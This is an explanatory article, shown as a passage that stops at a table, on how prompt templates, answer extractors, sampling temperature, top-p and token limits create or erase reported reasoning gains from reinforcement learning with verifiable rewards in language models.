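# How evaluation settings create or erase reported reasoning gains from reinforcement learning

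## How a reasoning score is produced and when a gain is only apparent

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and computer code. The model writes a solution, the program compares the final answer with a stored key and rewards a match, and the training algorithm makes rewarded solutions more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It took an existing method, in which a second neural network scores the model's answers, and replaced that network with a checking function.

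Papers on RLVR usually claim that the model scores higher on reasoning benchmarks after training. The best-known claim is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Some twenty months later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the gains from RLVR as substantial and what RL adds to the model as unclear.

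One model may score higher than another because it solves more problems or because of how the two were measured. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-ran published models under one protocol, and many reported gains shrank. Following a single problem through an evaluation shows how this can happen.

### One problem, from prompt to average

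The first problem on the 2024 AIME I exam is to find how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes, including her stop for coffee. The answer is 204.

An evaluation harness (the software that builds prompts, runs the model, extracts its answers and computes the score) first wraps this problem in a prompt template, which is fixed text placed around every problem. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, and instructs the assistant to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The wording varies between harnesses. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four public libraries that run the same science benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, and found that two require a last line of the form "Answer: B", a third requires the letter but doesn't specify where it should go, and the fourth only includes an instruction to think step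 by step.

The model then writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the harness draws one. A high temperature setting spreads the probability over more tokens, and a low one concentrates it on the most likely ones. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the harness always picks the most likely token. A second setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The libraries Epoch AI compared had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 for the same benchmark.

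The model stops writing when it finishes its answer or reaches the token limit. If it reaches the limit partway through the algebra, the text does not contain the correct answer, 204, and the harness marks the problem wrong.

If the solution reaches its end, a program called the answer extractor has to find the final answer in a page or more of text. Many extractors search for the LaTeX command that draws a box, as in `\boxed{204}`. A solution that ends with "so the walk takes 204 minutes" is equally correct, but an extractor that searches only for boxes returns nothing, and a missing answer normally counts as wrong. After extraction, an equivalence check decides whether the extracted string and the answer key mean the same thing. AIME answers are whole numbers, so little can go wrong at this step. On other benchmarks the key may be a fraction, and a check that compares strings character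 by character will reject 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend testing whether the expressions are equal, because exact matching can produce spurious gains.

The last step is averaging. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Papers usually estimate it by sampling k answers and taking the share that are right, a figure many of them label avg@k. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem at temperature 0.6. If 24 of the 64 answers to the walking problem are right, its estimated pass@1 is 24/64, or 37.5%. The benchmark score is the mean of these estimates over all the problems. Greedy decoding needs only one answer per problem, but DeepSeek reported that it didn't use it because, with models that write long solutions, it produced more repetition and made scores vary a lot between checkpoints.

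Pass@k is something else, although the name looks similar. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator. Sample n answers, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, about 78%. The tempting shortcut of plugging the 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The choice between the two metrics matters a good deal: their code-writing model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with a hundred.

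Published AIME scores come from very different versions of this procedure. According to the survey by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Oat-Zero's developers evaluated their RL-trained model with a single greedy answer of at most 3,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek evaluated its smaller models with 64 samples of up to 32,768 tokens.

### The benchmarks and the starting models

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. The last column shows how many percentage points one more correct answer adds to the score.

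| Benchmark | Content | Problems | One problem is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems with numerical answers | 1,319 in the test set | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics at five levels of difficulty | 500 | 0.2 |
| AIME | Hard competition problems with whole-number answers | 30 a year | 3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | Easier competition problems that lead up to AIME | 40 | 2.5 |
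| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 school and professional subjects | about 14,000 in the test set | 0.007 |

The "before" score is the score of the starting model, which may be a base, instruction-tuned or distilled model. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or put answers in a particular place, so it may state an answer in passing and then keep writing. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions and good responses, and is meant to be prompted in a fixed chat format. A distilled model has been trained on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger models. Distilled models already write long solutions in a regular format before RL begins.

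The size of a gain depends on which model it is measured against, even when the scores are accurate. R1-Zero scored 62 points higher than its base model on a set of AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model made from the same base, scored 39.2% on those problems, and R1-Zero's lead over it is 39 points.

### The gain identity

Call the share of problems that a model really solves its true score, and the difference between the reported score and the true one its measurement error. Subtracting one model's reported score from the other's gives

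observed gain = true gain + (measurement error on the trained model − measurement error on the starting model).

This is plain bookkeeping and holds whatever the source of the errors.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems both before and after training. The extractor reads only answers placed inside a box. It finds all 60 correct answers after training but only 45 before, because the starting model writes the other 15 outside the box. The starting model's score is therefore 15 points too low, which produces a reported gain of 15 points even though training did not change the number of problems solved.

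If the extractor missed 15 answers from each model, both would score 45 and the errors would cancel. Unequal errors can also understate the trained model's gain. Suppose the trained model solves 80 problems and the starting model solves 60. If the extractor reads all of the starting model's answers but only three quarters of the trained model's, both score 60 and the real 20-point gain disappears. If it reads only half of the trained model's answers, that model scores 40 and the report shows a 20-point loss.

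Scoring errors cancel out of a reported gain only if they change both scores by the same number of points. An extractor that reads the same 75% of correct answers before and after training still shrinks the gain. If a model solves 40 of 100 problems before training and 60 after, the reported scores are 30 and 45, so a true gain of 20 points becomes 15. Chance errors do not cancel either, because they vary independently in the two runs. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points.

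Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, applied the identity to real outputs. He had the base model Qwen2.5-7B and a model trained from it by RL answer 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and then scored the same texts twice. The gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, and 9.8 points with one that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the running text. Lyu calls the difference of 20.8 points the format gain. The second extractor only approximates the truth, and Lyu notes that 9.8 is itself too high because the extractor misses some of the base model's answers. He found almost no format gain in multiple-choice results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, so the error is not always large.

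Extraction can be judged right or wrong, because the text either states the correct answer or does not. Templates, temperatures and token limits are harder to judge, because changing them changes the text itself. A model may solve 60 problems under one template and 50 under another, and neither number is the true score. The evaluator therefore has to adopt a convention, either giving both models identical settings or finding the best settings for each. Hochlehnert and colleagues favour tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then holding them fixed across benchmarks. Both conventions seem defensible, but the identity rules out a comparison in which the trained model gets settings that suit it and the starting model gets whatever settings were already in the configuration file.

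There is reason to expect unequal errors after RLVR because the reward depends on where the model puts its answer as well as whether the answer is correct. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the common form of the reward, in which a program extracts the answer from the box and assigns a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The chance of earning the reward is the chance of solving the problem multiplied by the chance that a correct answer appears where the program can extract it, and training can raise either one. DeepSeek also added a reward for format alone, weighted equally with the accuracy reward.

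Some large gains are still credible. R1-Zero's rise could be entirely an artefact only if the base model had solved 77.9% of the AIME problems and the harness had missed four in five of its correct answers. That is very hard to believe when the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%. The gains of 5 or 15 points that smaller projects report could much more plausibly be only apparent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers in a 2025 essay and argued that most of them had under-reported the starting model's score.

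### Usable answers and better reasoning

The 15-point gain in the worked example is real in one practical sense. If the next program in a pipeline takes its input from the box, the trained model delivers 60 usable answers and the starting model 45. Strict scoring, which counts an answer only in the requested format, measures this difference, so it can support a paper's claim that training makes a model deliver more usable answers.

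A gain is evidence of better reasoning, rather than better format-following, only if it remains under lenient scoring, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the text. The two abilities can move in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1, a later and more elaborately trained model than DeepSeek-V3, scored about 41 points higher on AIME but about 3 points lower on IFEval, a benchmark for format-following. If one extra sentence in the prompt would have made the starting model put its answers in the box, RL was an expensive way to achieve that.

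Researchers also disagree about the part of a gain that does not come from format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an experiment on 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong under greedy decoding but got right after RL. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. The paper concludes that short RL training mostly brings out abilities the model already had, while longer training adds a modest improvement in reasoning. The experiment is small, and solving a problem once in 64 attempts does not mean the model can solve it reliably (the base model's pass@1 on these problems was 23.5%). *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did find gains at pass@128 in a controlled setting, but only where earlier training had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were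 at the edge of what the model could do.

Whether a gain counts as "better reasoning" depends on whether the term means solving the same problems more reliably or solving problems that were out of reach. Pass@k at large k is the usual test of the second, but measurement error also affects this test. Suppose the two models that each solve 60% of problems have a 60% chance of being right on every sample, and that the starting model boxes a random three quarters of its correct answers while the trained model boxes all of them. At one sample, the strict scores are 45% and 60%. At eight samples they are 99.2% and 99.9%, because a model with eight attempts will almost always box a correct answer at least once. A pure format gain can therefore make the trained model lead at pass@1 and the starting model catch up as k grows.

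## Prompt templates and worked examples in the prompt

A base model given only the walking problem may continue with a solution, but it could also plausibly continue with a second exam problem or a forum post from someone stuck on the same question. The prompt template is meant to make a solution the most likely continuation. Whether it succeeds depends on what the model saw in training, so the same prompt can work well for the trained model and poorly for the starting model, or the reverse.

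### What the parts of a prompt do

A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, usually with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for this purpose and that don't appear in ordinary text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained on conversations that all contain these tokens, so it writes an answer after the one that opens the assistant's turn. A base model whose training data lacked these tokens has learned nothing about what should follow them.

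The system message comes before the user's first turn and contains the developer's standing instructions. These often include the format instruction, which tells the model where to put its answer. A request for a boxed answer helps a base model only to the extent that boxed answers followed similar sentences in its training text. An instruction's position can matter as well as its wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same reasoning instruction in the system message for mathematics models and after the question for all other models.

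Few-shot prompting puts several solved problems before the new one. In principle this suits a base model best, because it has learned to continue patterns. After four solutions that each end in a boxed answer, the model is likely to box the fifth answer too. But the examples also influence the length and style of the solution, so four short solutions make a short fifth one more likely, even when the problem needs two pages.

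Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared DeepSeek's R1 template, the template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, and no template at all. This is what each puts around the walking problem:

| Template | Before the problem | After the problem |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A description of a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, each inside its own tags; a label for the user | A label for the assistant; the tag that opens the reasoning |
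| Qwen-Math | A marker that opens the system message; "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`."; markers that close the system message and open the user's turn | Markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |

The R1 template is in plain English, so a base model can at least process it as the start of a transcript, whereas the Qwen-Math template relies on special tokens.

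### Scores under each template, before and after RL

Liu and colleagues first tested whether six base models would try to answer a question or merely continue the text. They gave each model 500 problems from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the responses. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, answered least often of the six. The Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every time.

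The next test measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math base models, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and two other mathematics benchmarks.

| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
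| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The larger model solved 345 of the 500 MATH-500 problems when it saw only the problem, and none when the problem was placed inside the R1 template. The zero more likely reflects a failure to put answers where the scorer could read them than a complete loss of mathematical ability, although the published scores can't separate unread answers from wrong ones. The ranking of the prompts also changes with the benchmark. A prompt with four solved examples scores higher than the Qwen-Math template on MATH-500, by 17 points for the small model and 11 for the large one, but lower on the five-benchmark average.

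Liu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen2.5-Math base models do best with no template because of their pretraining data. They point out that Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from chat data, and the models may have trained on text that joined each question directly to its answer. If so, a bare question matches the format they were trained on, and they are not really base models. The scores are consistent with this hypothesis but don't prove it.

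They then trained the 1.5B model by RL under each of the three templates, using four sets of questions. With a suitable question set, the average score reached about 40% under every template. The apparent gain from RL was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template. Liu and colleagues infer that the unsuitable templates first destroy an ability the model has, and that RL then rebuilds it. A paper that used only the R1 template would have reported a fivefold improvement, although removing the template would have produced most of that gain without RL.

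One result from the same experiment strongly supports this reading. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K gave the best final score and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test problems. GSM8K's grade-school problems can't teach competition mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability the model already had.

With the R1 template, however, training on a narrow set of questions levelled off at a lower score. If the template only hid an intact ability, any questions on which the model could earn some reward should have been enough to restore it. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the mismatch is large, more of the improvement has to come from RL itself, which then needs a broad set of questions. So it is fair to describe most of the 32 points as RL recovering the loss, but perhaps not all of them. These training curves also come from a single small model with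 unusual pretraining.

Results for a Llama model in the same paper suggest that the effect is not confined to Qwen. Liu and colleagues took a 3B Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, which averaged 6.0%, and trained it further on mathematics questions joined directly to their answers. Its average fell to 0.14%. RL with the R1 template then raised its average to 20.7% and its MATH-500 score from 0.6% to 50.0%. Training on solved problems is unlikely to have made the model worse at mathematics. The drop more likely occurred because the model was trained on questions without a template and then tested with one, but the paper reports no score without a template, so this is a guess.

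The size of the gain for the same group's finished models, called Oat-Zero, depends on the template used to test the starting model. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B version with the Qwen-Math template, and it averages 51.4%. That is 24.9 points above the starting model's score with that template, but 13.2 points above its score with no template, which they report in the same table. For the 1.5B version, the gains are 17.9 and 9.0 points. In both cases, about half of the larger gain depends on giving the starting model a template that doesn't suit it.

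### Models that need their template

Evaluators should not drop templates for every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts on models that had already been distilled, fine-tuned on written solutions, or trained further by RL. The first prompt placed a mathematics instruction inside the model's own chat template, asking for step-by-step reasoning and a last line with the answer in a box. The second used the chat template with no instruction, and the third was the question alone. The models did best with the instruction and the template together, and their accuracy fell when the template was missing.

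Some of that fall may come from scoring. Only the mathematics instruction asked for a box, and the harness extracted answers by looking for LaTeX, so a model without the instruction may have been less likely to write its answer in a form the harness could find. The comparison between the bare template and the bare question does not have this problem, because neither asks for a box. Hochlehnert and colleagues contrast their result with the Qwen2.5-Math base models, which may do better without a prompt.

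Together, the two findings show that no template is neutral between a base model and the model trained from it. The problem is much smaller when RL starts from a distilled model, because the models before and after RL were both trained with the same chat template and lose accuracy without it. An evaluator can therefore fairly use that template for both.

### A prompt with no meaning

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to its prompt by running it on MATH-500 with prompts from earlier work and two of their own. One of their own simply introduced the question as a "Math Problem", and the other put a paragraph of lorem ipsum placeholder text before the question. They also recorded how often the scoring program could read an answer from the response.

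| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Responses with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default system message | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem" and the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from an RL project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Long mathematics instruction of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Lorem ipsum and the question | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The mock Latin prompt scored highest. Its score was 19.4 points above that of the developer's own prompt and almost exactly matched the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues obtained with no template.

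Better formatting explains only a little of this. The lorem ipsum prompt raised the share of readable responses by 5.2 points over the default, so even if every one of those extra responses was correct, about 14 of the 19.4 points would remain unexplained. The "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable responses than the default and still scored 6.4 points higher. The prompts evidently change how the model solves problems as well as where it writes the result.

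Shao and colleagues found that, under the default prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in about 65% of its solutions, although it cannot run the code. Solutions with code are correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised accuracy by 15.0 points for the 7B model and 24.2 for the 1.5B model. If code worked equally well on the problems where the 7B model does not normally use it, switching to code on every problem would raise its score from 49.4% to 60.9%, which could account for 11.5 of the 15.0 points. RL also raises the share of solutions with code, to over 90%, so the added sentence reproduces part of the effect of training.

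The effect of the lorem ipsum paragraph is less clear. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen's chat template inserts its default system message whenever a harness supplies none, and that this happened in the code of Hochlehnert and colleagues. An evaluator may therefore send a system message without knowing it. The model may also have received the request for a boxed answer along with the lorem ipsum text, which would help explain how 84% of the responses contained a readable answer.

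This sensitivity affects reported gains. In their main experiments, Shao and colleagues used the default prompt, with which the untrained model scored 49.4%. RL with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points to 78.5%, and RL with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points to 70.8%. Measured against the untrained model's score with the lorem ipsum prompt, those gains shrink to 9.7 and 2.0 points. This comparison favors the untrained model, because it uses the best of five prompts for that model and only one prompt for the trained models. Shao and colleagues also report that their training results hold under other prompts, although the starting score varies. Still, neither random rewards nor lorem ipsum contains any information about mathematics, yet each raised this model's score on this benchmark by about 20 points.

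### Pass@k also depends on the prompt

It is tempting to think that at large k the sheer number of samples makes the prompt irrelevant. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a short formal argument against this. Let L be the loss on a correct output, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces it. One sample then succeeds with probability e^(−L), and k independent samples succeed at least once with probability

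pass@k = 1 − (1 − e^(−L))^k.

A prompt that lowers the loss L therefore raises pass@k for every k. The paper also shows that a prompt that reduces the loss by less than δ multiplies pass@1 by less than e^δ. For δ = 0.1, this is a relative improvement of at most 10.5%. The argument treats one particular text as the correct output, but the same reasoning applies to the combined probability of all acceptable solutions to a mathematics problem.

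Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of samples under one template and 10% under another. Its pass@64 is then 73% under the first and 99.9% under the second. Changing the base model's template can therefore overturn a claim that RL solves problems "beyond the base model". To account for this, Liu and colleagues chose the most suitable template for each base model before measuring pass@8.

### Which prompts make a fair comparison

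Evaluators can give both models the same prompt, give each its native prompt, or search for the best prompt for each. All three methods seem fair, but based on the evidence above, they can produce very different measured gains.

Giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same prompt is the easiest rule to defend, since only the weights differ. In practice the shared prompt is nearly always the one used in RL, which favours the trained model because it has had thousands of updates to adapt to it. A shared prompt containing only the question could instead favour a Qwen2.5-Math base model. Using the same prompt measures only how training changed the model's response to that prompt, which may be all that matters to a developer whose product already has a fixed prompt. It is weak evidence about reasoning, because the R1 template can reduce a model's MATH-500 score from 69% to zero.

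Native prompts measure how well each model performs when people run it as its developer intended. They work well for comparing two models with post-training, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend them for instruction-tuned models. But a base model may have no native prompt. Qwen2.5-Math comes with a chat template, but using it with the default system message gives about 50% on MATH-500, although the model can reach 69%. Using native prompts therefore favours the trained model in this family, but it might not when the base model's developer recommends few-shot examples.

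Most RLVR papers want to claim that training added something a better prompt could not, and the right standard for that claim is to compare the models with the best prompt for each. This tends to favour the starting model, since base models seem to gain most from a change of prompt and critics usually search harder for prompts that suit them. Liu and colleagues compared the best of several prompts for the starting model with a single prompt for Oat-Zero, so their 13.2-point gain is more likely too small than too large. A search can also pick a prompt that scored well by luck. This hardly matters with four prompts and gaps of ten points on 500 problems, but the best score from a hundred prompts on the 30 problems of an AIME would be very weak evidence. The evaluator should choose the prompts on other problems and then test once.

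One fair objection to the best-prompt rule is that nobody would have thought to use lorem ipsum as a prompt. If an ability appears only under a prompt that takes luck to find, a model that shows it under any ordinary prompt is more useful, and RL deserves credit for that. But this objection barely applies when the prompt is just the bare question, since that is the first thing anyone could try.

The simplest remedy is to report the starting model's score twice, once with the training template and once with the best prompt found for it. The difference between the two scores is the part of the reported gain that a change of prompt alone would have produced. For Oat-Zero-7B, this is 11.7 of the 24.9 points, which leaves a gain of 13.2 points over the best prompt.

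## Temperature, top-p and token limits

After the evaluator fixes the prompt, the harness samples the solution one token at a time. Temperature and top-p control how strongly sampling favors the tokens the model rates most probable, and the token limit caps the solution's length. These settings are not part of the model, but each can change the starting model's score much more than the trained model's.

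### How one temperature can treat two models differently

At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a number z_i, called a logit. The harness converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. A smaller T widens the gaps between logits, so the leading token takes a larger share. As T approaches zero it takes everything, which is greedy decoding.

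If a model is choosing between two tokens and the correct one's logit is higher by d, sampling at temperature T picks the correct token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). Suppose a problem requires 20 such choices in a row, and one wrong choice makes the final answer wrong. Suppose also that the correct token's logit is higher by 2 at every choice in the starting model and by 5 in the trained model.

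| Decoding | Starting model succeeds | Trained model succeeds | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 7.9% | 87.4% | 79.5 points |
| T = 0.6 | 49.6% | 99.5% | 49.9 points |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Both models give the right token the highest probability at every step, and training only raises that probability. At T = 1 the starting model picks the right token 88% of the time, but most of its solutions fail because an error at any of the 20 steps is enough to make them wrong. The 79.5-point gain is real for anyone who samples at T = 1, but lowering the temperature would have produced it without any training.

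Unlike the errors in this example, real errors are not independent. A model may notice an error and correct it, and errors tend to cluster on hard problems. The right token also doesn't always have the highest logit. Suppose that at one of the trained model's 20 choices, the wrong token's logit is 1 higher than the right token's. Greedy decoding then fails every time, while sampling succeeds 16% of the time at T = 0.6 and 24% at T = 1, so a higher temperature now helps. The example shows that temperature can create or erase a gain, but not which temperature suits a particular model.

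Top-p also affects the score, because once the likeliest tokens add up to p, the harness drops all the others. A common pair of settings is T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. If the harness applies the temperature first, as is usual, the right token in the toy starting model has a probability of 96.6%. That exceeds the threshold on its own, so the harness drops the wrong token and success rises from 50% to 100%. At T = 0.7 the right token has only 94.6%, so the wrong one can still be sampled and success is 33%. In a real model, the right token's lead varies from step to step, so the score wouldn't change so abruptly. But a temperature means little unless the paper also gives the top-p value.

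### What happens to real models

RL seems to widen the lead of a model's most likely next tokens over the rest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares two models' entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely over the possible next tokens. On AMC 2023 at a temperature of 0.6, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had an entropy of 0.22. Raising its temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, about the same as the starting model's at a temperature of 0.6. The starting model's accuracy dropped at temperatures above 1.0, while the RL model's stayed fairly stable. The main experiments used 0.6 because both models performed best at that temperature.

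Sampling temperature can greatly change a reported gain. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling and at a temperature of 0.25. The lower temperature raised the base model's score from 39.0% to 63.1% and the instruction-tuned model's from 73.1% to 75.4%. Post-training therefore appears to add 34.1 points with ordinary sampling but only 12.3 at the lower temperature.

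That comparison involves general post-training, but *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives similar figures for RLVR. Karan and Du trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the standard RL algorithm in this literature, and it reached 78.5% on MATH-500. The starting model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at a low temperature, so the gain is either 28.9 or 9.5 points, depending on the baseline. The 19.4-point rise from lowering the temperature happens to equal the rise that Shao and colleagues got from a paragraph of lorem ipsum, but the two effects may well overlap, so they can't simply be added. Karan and Du give no low-temperature score for the GRPO model. If a low temperature also raised its score by a couple of points, the gain with both models at low temperature would be somewhat above 9.5 points.

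Sampling temperature seems to lower base models' scores mostly when it is well above 0.6. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports MATH-500 scores for three base models under greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and the two settings never differ by more than 1.4 points. Temperature is therefore unlikely to explain a large MATH-500 gain in a paper that samples both the base and RL-trained models at 0.6, but it may explain most of the gain if both are sampled at 1.0.

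RL-trained models can also be sensitive to temperature. In *Universal Reasoner* (2025), raising the temperature from greedy decoding to 0.6 lowered the average score of a GRPO-trained Qwen model from 44.8% to 40.3%, and that of a GRPO-trained Llama model from 30.6% to 25.3%. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) reports that pass@1 was much lower at a temperature of 1.0 than under greedy decoding for both the base and GRPO models. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), in contrast, found that RL-trained models often improved as the temperature rose. It attributes this to RL leaving many useful tokens in the middle of the ranking, where greedy decoding never picks them, much as in the modified toy case. Each of these results comes from a paper that proposes a different training method, so none is strong evidence on its own, but together they count against the idea that RL makes a model insensitive to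 temperature.

Greedy decoding is a poor choice for evaluating distilled models. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares greedy scores with averages over four samples at a temperature of 0.6, using the same trained checkpoints. The scores differ by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math but by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because greedy decoding makes that model repeat itself endlessly.

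### The sweeps and the settings in published papers

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the broadest test of these settings, using nine models that were either distilled, trained by RL from a distilled model, or fine-tuned on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, kept top-p at 0.9, and averaged each score over several runs. A single model's accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. When they held the temperature at 0.8 and varied top-p from 0 to 1, scores changed by up to 8 points.

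Higher temperatures raised these models' peak accuracy but made their scores less stable, while higher top-p values generally helped without reducing stability. So models that write long solutions can gain from a temperature that would hurt a base model. However, the sweeps measure how much each model's own score changes. If the scores of a starting model and its RL version rise and fall together, the gain from RL could stay the same across settings.

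The same group tabulated the settings that developers had used for their AIME 2024 scores. A selection:

| Model | Training | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL from a distilled model | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| II-Thought-1.5B | RL from a distilled model | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | RL from a distilled model | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
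| LIMR | RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Fine-tuning on written solutions | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |

The projects that started from distilled models mostly copied DeepSeek's settings and differ only in how many answers they averaged. The projects with unusual settings started from Qwen2.5-Math, and Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves cap solutions at 4,096 tokens for that family. It is therefore safer to compare DeepScaleR with STILL-3 than to compare either with Oat-Zero. The table lists only how developers tested their finished models, but a gain also depends on how they tested the starting model.

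### Tuning the settings for each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues sensibly advise tuning these settings for each model and then holding them fixed. Changing the temperature requires no training, so if a starting model does badly only because an evaluator sampled it at 1.0, its low score is a poor baseline for measuring what RL achieved. Keeping one setting for every benchmark also stops evaluators from picking a different favourable temperature for each.

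Reporting only the best score across temperatures introduces selection bias. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the 1.5B distilled model's AIME score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points from one run to the next. Even if temperature made no difference, an evaluator who ran this model once at each of 11 temperatures and reported the best score would overstate its average score by about 7.6 points on average, because the highest of 11 independent normal draws lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging ten runs at each temperature would reduce the overstatement to about 2.4 points.

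Much of this bias cancels out of the gain if both models go through the same search, but not if a developer tunes only the new model and copies the starting model's score from an earlier paper. As with prompts, choosing the settings on other problems avoids the bias for both models. For AIME 2024, a developer could use earlier years of the exam, although the models may have seen those problems in training.

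Evaluators can also match the models' randomness instead of their temperature, as the entropy comparison above did by running the RL model at temperature 0.9 and the starting model at 0.6. This makes most sense for pass@k, where a model that spreads its probability more widely has an advantage simply because its samples differ more. It is harder to justify for pass@1, since it may move the trained model away from the temperature at which it performs best.

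### Token limits

Under a token limit, a model gets credit only for solutions it finishes, so its score is the share it finishes multiplied by the accuracy of those solutions. RL can raise either factor. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide unusually clear evidence of this in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained two distilled models by RL with a maximum of 8,192 tokens per solution, and tested each model before and after training under two token limits. The default temperature was 0.6 and the default top-p was 0.95. Scores are percentages.

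| Model and benchmark | Before RL, 32,768 tokens | After RL, 32,768 tokens | Before RL, 8,192 tokens | After RL, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 51.7 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 84.3 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 19.2 | 32.0 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 | 68.1 |

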